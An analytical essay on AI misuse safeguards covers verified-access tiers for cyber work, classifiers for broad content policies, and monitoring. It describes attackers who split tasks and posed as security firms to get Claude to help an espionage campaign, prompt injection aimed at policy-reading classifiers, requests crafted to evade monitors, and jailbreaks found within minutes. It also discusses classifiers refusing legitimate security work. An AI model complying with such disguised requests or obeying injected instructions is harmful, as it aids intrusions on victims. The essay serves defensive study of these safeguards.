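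Anthropic keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, and Cisco Talos advises security teams to audit their own refusal rates. Both sources can understate how often classifiers block legitimate work, because people who are refused often enough take their security work elsewhere, as Hugging Face and techtipsy's engineer did. The recorded refusal rate then falls even though the classifier hasn't improved. Recording the work before anyone chooses a model avoids this bias.

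Finally, the testers must use the same classifier version and thresholds as the red-teamers. The clean result of Fable 5's bug bounty was a considerable success if the classifiers in that test blocked 2 per cent of incident-response work, but much less of one at 40 per cent.

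## Can verified access supply what the text of a request lacks?

Many of the professionals whom cyber classifiers block could verify their identity, which can't be established from the text of their requests. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a system that uses this kind of verification. A classifier identifies the field an answer belongs to, such as advanced virology or advanced cybersecurity, and the system then checks whether the user has credentials for that field. Anyone can get harmless answers, nobody can get clearly harmful ones, and only users with the right credentials can get the answers in between.

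Under verified or trusted access, developers loosen safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Giving penetration testers this access also makes the public classifier's task easier, because it can then block exploit development as a topic without having to infer intent. That is closer to the task that classifiers have done well in biology. Wybitul argues that verified access would also stop attackers who split a forbidden project into innocent technical questions, because the specialised questions would require credentials too. This works less well in cybersecurity, where many of those questions concern ordinary programming.

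Verified access makes a wide topic block much less disruptive for legitimate users. It doesn't make the classifier stronger, so an attacker can still jailbreak the block.

### What a checked identity is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of suspicious transcript is 20 times as common among people misusing a model as among legitimate users. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, such a transcript multiplies the odds of misuse by 20. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, they become 20 to 1,000, or a chance of about 2 per cent. If the user belongs to a verified group in which the odds are only 1 to 100,000, the chance of misuse after the same transcript is about 0.02 per cent. A developer could reasonably block the first user and answer the second, even though both typed the same words.

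Verification could produce that hundredfold difference if it admitted most professionals and very few attackers. For example, verified users might send 90 per cent of 1,000,000 legitimate security requests and 0.9 per cent of 1,000 harmful ones.

| Group | Legitimate requests | Harmful requests | Chance of misuse after a suspicious transcript | False flags per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 50 |
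| Verified users | 900,000 | 9 | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| Everyone else | 100,000 | 991 | 16.5% | 5 |

Flags on the public service become much more informative, because most of the people who used to cause false alarms have left. If the developer blocks all security requests from unverified users, it stops 99.1 per cent of the misuse and 10 per cent of the legitimate work. With text alone and an overlap of D = 0.4, catching even 95 per cent of misuse meant flagging at least 55 per cent of legitimate requests. Verifying identity can improve on that limit because it adds information that the text doesn't contain.

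The result depends on how many attackers get verified. If verified users sent 9 per cent of the harmful requests instead of 0.9 per cent, the chance that a suspicious transcript from one of them was misuse would rise tenfold, to 0.2 per cent. Nobody has published the real figures.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The tiers cover its models from Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 onward.

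| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations that test such systems | Up to 25 |

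Individuals need government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation must run background checks and control the devices its staff use. An in-house red team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. It must then show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access.

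Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious intent. Few honest customers need anything on this list, so a classifier can enforce it much as the early weapons classifiers enforced their bans. The public classifier can screen for a topic and the classifier for verified users can screen for obvious abuse, but neither will catch a verified tester who quietly attacks a system without permission.

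Monitoring is supposed to cover that gap. Customers must normally let Anthropic retain their data, and people review the flags its automated systems raise. But organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for the Fable or Mythos models can keep it, which leaves Anthropic less to review. Approval covers only independent bug hunting and work on the customer's own systems. A firm that works for clients must apply again for each service it sells, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

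### OpenAI's tiers, and a model trained to say yes

In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, verified defenders get fewer classifier refusals when they analyse malware, reverse engineer programs or check patches (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how far the company relies on the user's identity. A user asks the model to test a published exploit on a live server, and the request contains no evidence of who owns the server. GPT-5.5 with ordinary trusted access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for users who have passed stronger checks, complies.

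In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests, and Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model responded to a set of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing a login:

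| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Switching off the system-level safeguards raised the share of requests answered by only half a percentage point, because the model still refused 98 per cent of them. An access programme that only exempts professionals from classifiers would therefore do little for people who do offensive security work. OpenAI had to train a separate model for them. The figures come from OpenAI's own test and measure how often the models responded, not whether the answers worked. They also can't show whether the 5 per cent of requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses are the ones it should refuse.

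OpenAI controls both tiers through identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations. According to its July system card, trusted access doesn't remove monitoring or permit the highest-risk kinds of help. But access is widening. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), companies such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cisco may build the models into security products and use them in work for customers. OpenAI then depends partly on those companies to know who the customers are.

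### How biology access differs

OpenAI also runs Trusted Access for Biology Research, which gives vetted organisations higher-risk, dual-use answers from its mainline models. OpenAI checks the institution and the intended use, and keeps monitoring the account. Unlike the cyber programme, this one is open only to organisations. That restriction probably excludes fewer people than it would in cybersecurity, since advanced biology usually needs a laboratory, while many bug hunters and open-source maintainers work alone. Anthropic's cyber tiers leave its biology safeguards in place, and it runs a separate programme for scientists.

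The bigger difference is that a verified virologist hardly ever needs instructions for a weapon, whereas a verified penetration tester needs working exploits, which are exactly what an intruder wants. The developer can relax the outer part of the biology policy for virologists who need help with difficult experiments and keep the ban on weapons for everyone. A verified cyber account is more immediately useful to a criminal who gets hold of it, so the identity check has to be more reliable.

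### Impostors

An unchecked claim of authorisation is weak evidence that a request is legitimate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributes to the Chinese state, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The operators got Claude to comply by splitting the work into small requests and claiming to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive testing. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

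Under verified access, the operators would have needed documents to support that story. This would stop most impostors, but a state could supply real documents from a real company. Professional credentials also don't guarantee good conduct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another Chinese-speaking espionage group, whose operators included two undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. In a separate case, a criminal who extorted companies claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. Anthropic accepts bug bounty hunters for Defense Access, and an applicant with that record might look well qualified.

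### Stolen accounts and insiders

A criminal can also steal an account that has already been approved. Anthropic reports that one activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on other customers' API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used another stolen key for about three weeks. These were ordinary accounts, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. But it has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. One group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. It had defeated identity checks on other kinds of online service.

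If someone steals a verified account, the Bayesian calculation works against the developer, because reviewers treat the thief as a verified user. In the invented example, only about one in 5,000 suspicious transcripts from verified users is misuse, so a reviewer has good reason to ignore them. Signs that an account has changed hands, such as an unfamiliar device, may then be more useful than anything in the transcript.

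Both companies have made access harder to steal. Anthropic requires customers with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days. A theft that would have lasted three weeks would then last a week at most, if the thief had only the key. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived keys. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

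Such measures don't stop a person with legitimate access from sharing it. In April 2026 a group of outsiders used the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access when the story came out. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model and used it for harmless tasks. Anthropic said it was investigating the report.

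The risk grows with the number of people approved. If one approved user in 1,000 leaked or abused their access each year, independently of the others, a team of 75 would have a 7 per cent chance of at least one case in a year, and a programme with 20,000 users would have about 20 a year. Anthropic's caps on the higher tiers therefore make sense, but they also limit how many defenders the programme can help.

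### People who don't qualify

Verification excludes some groups of legitimate users more than others. Wybitul concedes that any such system raises problems of privacy and unequal access. Under Anthropic's rules, students and people learning on their own are likely to lose out. The list of eligible groups doesn't include students. A student might qualify as an individual researcher, and a university can apply as an organisation, but individuals can get only Defense Access, which doesn't include penetration testing or exploit development. People who want to learn those skills on their own must use a weaker or less restricted model.

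The same limit applies to experienced independent researchers. A small testing firm without accreditation or other public proof of its work can apply for Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Certificates and a trading history take time to acquire, so these rules make it harder for impostors to qualify, but they also favour established firms over new ones.

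Foreign organisations face a further obstacle because Anthropic considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI says it is restricting access in high-risk jurisdictions. These rules are sensible, because a state can apply in a real company's name, but they also keep out honest defenders in the same countries, whose hospitals and power companies need protection too.

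Even a defender who qualifies has to apply before an emergency. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. If Hugging Face had not already enrolled, it could not have waited two weeks in the middle of an intrusion. It also preferred to keep the data in-house, which is hard to reconcile with a programme that normally requires the provider to keep a copy.

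### What developers can do afterwards

Ryan Greenblatt, with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, made an early case for combining identity checks with monitoring in Redwood Research's January 2024 essay *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. They argue that a developer can prevent catastrophic misuse even if individual models remain easy to jailbreak. For biology, they would remove the dangerous knowledge from the main model and offer it through a separate service, where customers would show a passport and perhaps pay five times the usual price. Several different monitors would score each exchange, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. The developer would ban would-be attackers and report them to the police.

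Such monitors needn't be very good. Suppose that experts can read 0.1 per cent of the exchanges, that a weapon takes 100 queries, and that each harmful query has only a 5 per cent chance of being among those the experts read. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching the attacker before the last query is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Without identity checks, a banned attacker can open another account and continue. With them, the attacker needs another identity and may face prosecution.

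Redwood Research expected cybercrime to need a different approach. Since thousands of people already hack for a living, the main danger is that AI makes their labour cheaper. A developer that wanted to keep damage below $100 million might therefore be able to tolerate up to 100,000 criminal queries, whereas a few hundred could be too many in biology. But Greenblatt doubted that a developer could keep hacking ability out of its main model or check every user's identity. The 2026 programmes avoid both problems by putting classifiers on the main model and checking the identity of only those users who want more access.

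The calculation is much less reassuring for verified red teams, because it depends on a harmful query being 50 times as likely as an average one to reach an expert. If an attacker's requests look just like a professional's, each has only the average 0.1 per cent chance, and the probability that an expert sees at least one of 100 queries falls to about 10 per cent. The expert would still have to recognise the request as unauthorised.

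Attackers can also finish before anyone reviews a flag. Anthropic describes one breach in which criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and another in which attackers took about three hours to turn one stolen credential into full control of a company's cloud systems. In the 2025 espionage case, the attackers' sustained activity eventually exposed them, and Anthropic banned accounts over the following ten days, but by then they had broken into some targets.

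Enforcement after the fact still limits repeat attacks and improves the classifiers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all its bans in that period. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. It then extended its probes to cover warning signs the analysis revealed. OpenAI can block or ban an account, monitor it more closely, or invite the user to apply for trusted access. It admits that acting on whole accounts is "a coarse tool" and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

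OpenAI says that to widen access it needs more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A passport check establishes only who the user is. OpenAI also advises customers to define which systems their agents may access and to enforce those limits with permission settings. This helps honest customers control their agents but doesn't restrain dishonest ones, because customers choose the settings themselves. A stricter programme could require red teams to register each target and its owner's consent before a test. A monitor would then only have to check the address under attack against a list, which is far easier than inferring intent. Registration would slow urgent work and reveal clients' names to the developer, and a determined attacker could forge the consent. But it would give the developer a record of permission to check,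 which neither the request nor the user's identity provides.

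## Can classifiers protect a broad content policy?

Verified access suits security testers because they can prove their occupation. Most rules in an ordinary content policy have no equivalent check. Novelists don't need a licence to write violent scenes, and people shouldn't have to prove their identity before asking about suicide. To enforce such rules, classifiers must classify nearly every request by its text.

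A broad content policy covers many kinds of harm, such as fraud, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, extremism and illegal goods. For each kind, some harmless requests resemble harmful ones, as these invented examples show.

| Category | Forbidden request | Legitimate request that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Write a text message that poses as the recipient's bank | Write the same message for a bank's staff training |
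| Harassment | Write insults to send to a classmate | Write a bully's lines for a school play |
| Self-harm | Encourage someone to hurt themselves | Tell a counsellor which warning signs to ask about |
| Sexual content | Write an explicit scene | Explain an intimate medical examination to a patient |
| Extremism | Write a recruitment leaflet for a terrorist group | Summarise such a leaflet for a journalist |
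| Illegal goods | Explain where to buy illegal drugs | Explain to a marketplace's moderators how sellers disguise drug listings |

The two fraud requests could produce identical answers, so a classifier can't reliably separate them, just as it can't reliably separate a penetration tester's request from an intruder's. The self-harm requests are much easier to separate, because a list of warning signs doesn't read like encouragement. A broad policy contains both kinds of problem, so a developer can't expect the same accuracy across all of it.

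### How errors add up

Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers against weapons refused 0.05 per cent of traffic. Imagine 20 categories, each with a classifier that wrongly flags that share of all benign requests. If the errors are independent, the share of benign requests that at least one classifier flags is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰ ≈ 1.0%

If classifiers for 20 categories each wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of benign requests, and do so independently, together they flag about 9.5 per cent. Users would hardly notice the error rate for one category, but the combined rate can be a serious nuisance.

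In practice, classifiers' false positives overlap. A chapter of a crime novel, for example, might set off the classifiers for violence, drugs and fraud together. The combined false-positive rate lies between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates, so for 20 classifiers at 0.05 per cent each, it is between 0.05 and 1 per cent. Overlap lowers the combined rate but concentrates the refusals on fewer people. If crime writers and journalists send 2 per cent of requests and receive all the false flags, a combined rate of 0.3 per cent means that the classifiers wrongly block 15 per cent of their requests.

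A developer could instead fix the total false-positive rate at 0.05 per cent and divide it equally among the categories. If no two classifiers flagged the same benign request, each could wrongly flag only one in every 40,000 benign requests. Confirming such a low rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 120,000 benign requests with no false flags, and the developer would need to do this for every category.

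A policy that covers more categories also gives attackers more chances to break it. If each of 20 categories had an independent 5 per cent chance of falling to a certain amount of effort, the chance that at least one would fall would be about 64 per cent. Someone who only wants to embarrass the developer can attack the weakest category. Other attackers need a category that serves their purpose, and a fraudster gains nothing from a jailbreak that unlocks gory stories. If each category has its own classifier, the biology classifier also keeps working after the gore classifier has failed.

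### When people disagree about a rule

Anthropic's early chemical-weapons policy could take its list of substances from a treaty, but harassment has no equivalent list. If trained labellers disagree about whether a conversation breaks a rule, a classifier trained on their labels learns a mixture of their opinions, and later labels from other people can shift its decision boundary.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much people disagree. It introduces DynaBench, a collection of policies and simulated chatbot conversations. Three people checked 743 of its harder training examples, and agreement between their labels and the data set's had a kappa of 0.85. Kappa is 0 if labels match only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always match. The paper cites a kappa of 0.72 for WildGuard, an earlier data set and classifier, for whether an answer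 was a refusal. In an evenly split set, chance alone produces 50 per cent agreement, so a kappa of 0.72 means that two labellers disagree about 14 per cent of the time. Recognising a refusal is presumably easier than recognising hate speech.

Disagreement also makes a low false positive rate impossible to measure. If 1 per cent of the test requests labelled harmless really break the rule, a perfect classifier will flag them and appear to have a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Better training can't lower this apparent rate, which is 20 times the rate Cunningham and colleagues reported.

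One response is to write much longer rules. Cisco, which sells software for filtering AI traffic, now writes a definition of over 300 lines for each category, with a decision flowchart, worked examples and rules for separating it from neighbouring categories. A language model reads the whole document for every conversation. When two models disagree, an AI system looks for the ambiguous sentence and proposes a correction, which a human expert accepts or rejects.

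Cisco tested definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime on real chatbot conversations. Two leading models disagreed on up to 66 conversations in 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition, and on fewer than three in 1,000 when given a long one. On another set, three models given a long definition all agreed about users' intent more often than three people given the same document. Cisco found that people relied on remembered shortcuts instead of the written rules, and filed a conversation under one category without checking the others.

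This is a vendor's own account of a method it is building into its products, but the improvement is large and the explanation plausible. However, models can agree on the wrong label, because those trained on similar text may share mistakes. Whenever two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. A disagreement rate just under three in 1,000 would therefore mean an average error rate of at least about 0.15 per cent, counting misses and false alarms together, and any shared errors would raise it.

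A long definition also can't settle whether a particular joke ought to count as hate speech. Cisco has an expert decide what each category should mean, which gives the classifier a stable target even if many users would have chosen a different one. That stability is still useful to a company that must treat similar cases the same way.

Cisco also labels each conversation twice, once for whether the user intended harm and once for whether harmful material appeared. This helps with several of the neighbourhoods in the table. For example, a request for abuse that the model refuses is marked harmful only for intent, and abuse that the model produces unprompted is marked harmful only for content. But the labels don't separate the fraudster from the bank trainer, because the text doesn't show how their intentions differ.

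### Guard models with fixed categories

The oldest approach is a general guard model, a language model trained to sort conversations into a fixed list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, covers subjects such as violence, sexual content and self-harm, and WildGuard's data use 13 categories of harm. A developer can download such a model and run it without writing any rules, or add a category by describing it in the prompt.

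Describing a new category to a classifier does not work well. Hoover and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 a category called "Policy Violations", defined by the rules in each DynaBench policy, and it had an F1 score of 13.1 per cent. F1 is an average of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct) that stays low if either is low. Unless Llama Guard 3's flags were worse than random, it caught only about 7 or 8 per cent of violations.

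*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested how well guard models could judge whether AI agents had followed their instructions. Llama Guard was 42.6 per cent accurate and its successor, Llama Guard 2, was 57.5 per cent accurate. The newer model was probably no better at recognising violations. Llama Guard seems to have flagged almost every case, and Llama Guard 2 almost none. If about 42.6 per cent of the cases were violations, flagging everything would produce the first score and flagging nothing would produce the second. The models' F1 scores, 59.6 per cent and 0.2 per cent, also fit this explanation.

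These tests are somewhat unfair to guard models, because many of the rules have nothing to do with harm. One example rule in DynaGuard limits a response to three sentences, and another example concerns Air Canada, which had to honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly offered. A model could fail to enforce both rules and still recognise a threat. The results still show that giving a guard model a developer's own definition doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. This matters for a broad policy, because companies define unacceptable sexual content or political extremism differently.

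### Models that read the policy

A newer kind of classifier receives both the policy and the conversation, and reasons about whether the conversation violates the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models of this type. OpenAI notes that a traditional classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. A policy-reading model can apply a revised rule as soon as it is written, and its reasoning gives the developer some idea of why it flagged a conversation.

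Such models do use the policy they are given. *LPG* (2026) tested three with and without it. Their F1 scores were between 26.9 and 56.6 per cent with the policy and below 6 per cent without it, because without it they called almost everything safe. But the order of the rules also affected verdicts, though it should make no difference. When the researchers shuffled the rules, a small Qwen3 model kept the same verdict on only about 80 per cent of conversations, and a version that reasons first kept it on 89 per cent.

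*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared several classifiers on DynaBench and on its own test, AdaptiveSafety, which contains policies of up to 100 rules and records of AI agents' actions. About half the cases in each test break a rule. The false positive rates in this table are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

| Classifier | DynaBench: violations caught | DynaBench: permitted cases flagged | AdaptiveSafety: violations caught | AdaptiveSafety: permitted cases flagged |
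|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (fixed categories) | 2.2% | 0% | 26.2% | 8.4% |
| DynaGuard 8B (trained on DynaBench) | 68.9% | 9.1% | 73.0% | 44.8% |
| AdaGuard 8B (trained on AdaptiveSafety) | 74.9% | 21.4% | 82.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 74.9% | 9.1% | 93.8% | 41.6% |
| Jev (commercial service) | 71.9% | 5.1% | 88.2% | 23.4% |

Qwen3Guard, a recent successor to Llama Guard, misses nearly all the violations in DynaBench. Models that read the policy do far better, but each specialised model's false-alarm rate rises sharply on the other group's test, from 9.1 to 44.8 per cent for DynaGuard and from 3.2 to 21.4 per cent for AdaGuard. DynaBench's test rules don't appear in its training data, so DynaGuard can handle new rules in a familiar style, but it does much worse when the kind of conversation changes too.

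These rates are not directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent from biology, because both test sets consist of difficult cases, while Cunningham and colleagues measured the biology rate over all traffic. A classifier that wrongly flags 9.1 per cent of difficult benign requests, and no other benign requests, would flag 0.09 per cent of all benign traffic if difficult requests made up 1 per cent of it, and 0.9 per cent if they made up 10 per cent. A broad policy is probably closer to the second case, because fiction, health, relationships and news are among the things people discuss most with chatbots.

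Long policies are harder to apply. Hoover and colleagues found that Qwen3 became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. When they labelled training data, they had GPT-4o check one rule at a time because general models are most accurate that way. Training can help a good deal. On policies with 51 to 100 rules, AdaGuard's 8-billion-parameter model classified 88.4 per cent of AdaptiveSafety cases correctly, although it identified the exact set of broken rules in only 77.2 per cent.

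OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a stricter test, in which each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3 per cent, the smaller one 43.6 per cent, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool, 52.2 per cent. Average accuracy per policy is higher than these scores, because an error on any one policy loses the point. OpenAI doesn't state the number of policies, but if there were ten and the errors were independent, 46.3 per cent would correspond to 92.6 per cent accuracy on each. That may be tolerable for a single policy, but a developer who applied ten would mislabel the text under at least one of them about half the time on cases this hard.

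On more familiar moderation tasks, the models do better and differ less. OpenAI tested six models, from a small open one to GPT-5, on a public set of moderation examples from 2022, and their F1 scores were all between 78.7 and 82.9 per cent. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot, the scores were between 75.9 and 81.3 per cent. If the models' ability to understand the text were limiting their scores, GPT-5 should have scored well above the small model. Disputed labels are a likely reason that it didn't, though OpenAI's figures can't confirm this.

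Models that reason about a written policy can use a lot of computing power. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16 per cent of total compute in some launches, whereas Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers add about 1 per cent. A lightweight first-stage filter saves less as the number of subjects grows, because 20 filters that each escalate an independent 1 per cent of traffic would together escalate about 18 per cent. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard. Policy-reading models therefore suit rules that are new or change often, while dedicated classifiers suit the few subjects for which collecting labels is worthwhile.

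### Attacks on the classifier itself

A policy-reading model is vulnerable because the text it judges may contain instructions addressed to it. Feng and colleagues put the policy in a trusted part of the prompt and mark the conversation as untrusted, but a model can still follow instructions in the conversation. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its open models output "access granted" despite instructions not to. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 72.8 per cent of cases and the smaller one in 51.2 per cent. The models from which OpenAI made them did better, resisting in 78.0 and 63.9 per cent of cases respectively.

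OpenAI ran that test, and its tests of known jailbreaks, with the models acting as chatbots, a use it advises against. The results show a possible route of attack but don't measure how often it would fool a classifier. Such a failure would affect many categories at once, because one model applies all the rules. If each subject had its own classifier, an attacker who fooled one would not necessarily fool the others.

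Older classifiers are also vulnerable. Wang and colleagues tested five existing ones, and an attack aimed at the classifier beat them all, even though they had to guard only against bomb-making. Accuracy on DynaBench is little evidence of how well any of the newer models would resist an attacker who adapts.

### A probe for every category

A developer could also train a separate activation classifier, or probe, for each rule and run them all on the guarded model's internal activity. Computation is not an obstacle, since 20 probes of the size Cunningham and colleagues describe would need less than a thousandth of the computation of a small separate language model. A probe also only computes a score, so it can't follow instructions in the text as a model that reads the policy can.

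Each probe learns one fixed boundary from labelled examples, so a new rule requires new labels and new training. OpenAI also trains its probes separately for each model, so covering 20 categories in a family of three models would mean tuning and testing 60 probes, then repeating the work at the next release. Any disagreement among the labellers would carry over into all of the probes. The biology and cyber probes in the published studies each covered a single domain, so the studies don't show how much the false alarms of 20 probes would overlap.

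Probes are therefore most attractive as a first stage that uses little compute, with a model that reads the policy then judging what they flag. That model still has to decide whether a scene belongs in a novel, and the evidence above applies to its accuracy on such questions.

### What OpenAI protects most

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show how one large developer divides its effort. With system-level safeguards switched off, OpenAI measured how often the models avoided producing forbidden content in conversations from real traffic. It chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates are far higher than in normal use.

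| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 94.0% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Hate | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 91.7% | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 70.8% | 58.5% |
| Sexual content | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.8% | 97.3% | 97.4% |

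OpenAI notes that gore is the only category where the new models do clearly worse. Every gore score in OpenAI's table is a multiple of 1/65, so the test probably used only 65 conversations. If so, Sol failed six more than GPT-5.5, which could easily be chance. Luna failed 14 more, which is less likely to be chance.

The scores show that in most of these categories the model's own training already stops most violations, even on hard cases. They don't measure what a classifier would add, because no classifier was running, and they don't penalise the model for refusing legitimate requests.

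Besides relying on training, OpenAI monitors these categories after launch, further restricts sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18, and in 2025 described a two-stage check for self-harm. But it uses its full real-time monitoring system only for biology and cybersecurity, which are also the domains testers attack most intensively.

One reason for this is that violations are rare in ordinary traffic. Before launch, OpenAI had Sol write new final answers to past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 Sol turns would break the harassment policy and about 70 would break the sexual content policy. A harassment classifier that wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of turns would block about 50 harmless turns per 100,000 to stop at most 8.6 violations, or nearly six harmless turns for each violation. That ratio is too high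 to justify for harassment, though most people would accept a far higher one to stop a weapons recipe.

### Ten minutes or five hours

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) reports that experts took about five hours to develop a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories on the same model. Davies calls hours of work a rough measure, but a thirtyfold gap is too large for that imprecision to explain.

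The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, supports the same conclusion with evidence from more than one model. The institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they examined, often much more easily outside biological misuse. Protection could be uneven even within one category, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

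The institute offers two explanations, which have different implications for a broad policy. Developers may have built extra monitors only for biology, in which case they could protect other categories by doing the same work. Or categories with few benign uses may be easier to defend without harming legitimate users, in which case the same work would achieve less in other categories. Both are probably true, and comparing attack times can't separate their effects, because biology has had both advantages.

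Davies considers investment the most important factor. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in its robustness, so developers can't just wait for smarter models to defend every category. But the fraudster's message would still be the same as the bank trainer's, however much developers invested in classifiers. I expect dedicated work to close much of the gap for self-harm encouragement or recruitment leaflets, but much less of it for fraud.

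### Does every category need the same protection?

One reply is that developers should want uneven protection, because most violations of a content policy do limited damage. Someone who gets a model to write a cruel joke has not gained the means to kill thousands. If developers can tolerate occasional failures of this kind, they can also tolerate a classifier that experts can beat in ten minutes.

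A simple rule makes this precise. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, h the harm from allowing a harmful request, and c the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking is worthwhile when:

p × h > (1 − p) × c, or p > c ÷ (c + h)

If a harmful answer is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.01 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is only three times as bad, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. A classifier set correctly for rude jokes will therefore let many through. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off between reassurance and false positives in choosing how wide to make its safety margin. Twenty wide margins would leave novelists and journalists very little room to work.

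The UK institute argues that strong safeguards on the best models delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widespread. That delay is very valuable for help with a biological virus, but almost worthless for insults, because people and weak open models can already write them.

A harm's category is an imperfect guide to its severity, however. Fraud does its damage through volume. A message that fools one recipient in 10,000 and costs each victim $1,000 does ten cents of expected harm. A million such messages cost victims $100,000, and a criminal with one reliable jailbreak can have a model write and personalise them all. The effort needed to find a working jailbreak therefore matters about as much for fraud as for cybersecurity, although banks and phone companies can still catch some scams later.

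Self-harm is different again, because one bad answer can contribute to a death. The person at risk is usually a distressed user in a long conversation and rarely an expert attacker, so resistance to clever jailbreaks is the wrong thing to test. In OpenAI's simulations of difficult conversations of this kind, 85.6 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with the company's self-harm policy, compared with 86.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. Compliance would be much higher in normal conversations, but even occasional failures are hard to accept when the subject is self-harm. Refusing to discuss it would also be harmful.

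Sexual content involving children causes severe harm and, unlike most content the policy covers, has few legitimate uses. A developer can treat it much as it treats chemical weapons, with a dedicated classifier and a low threshold for blocking. This inconveniences few people apart from moderators, investigators and those who support victims.

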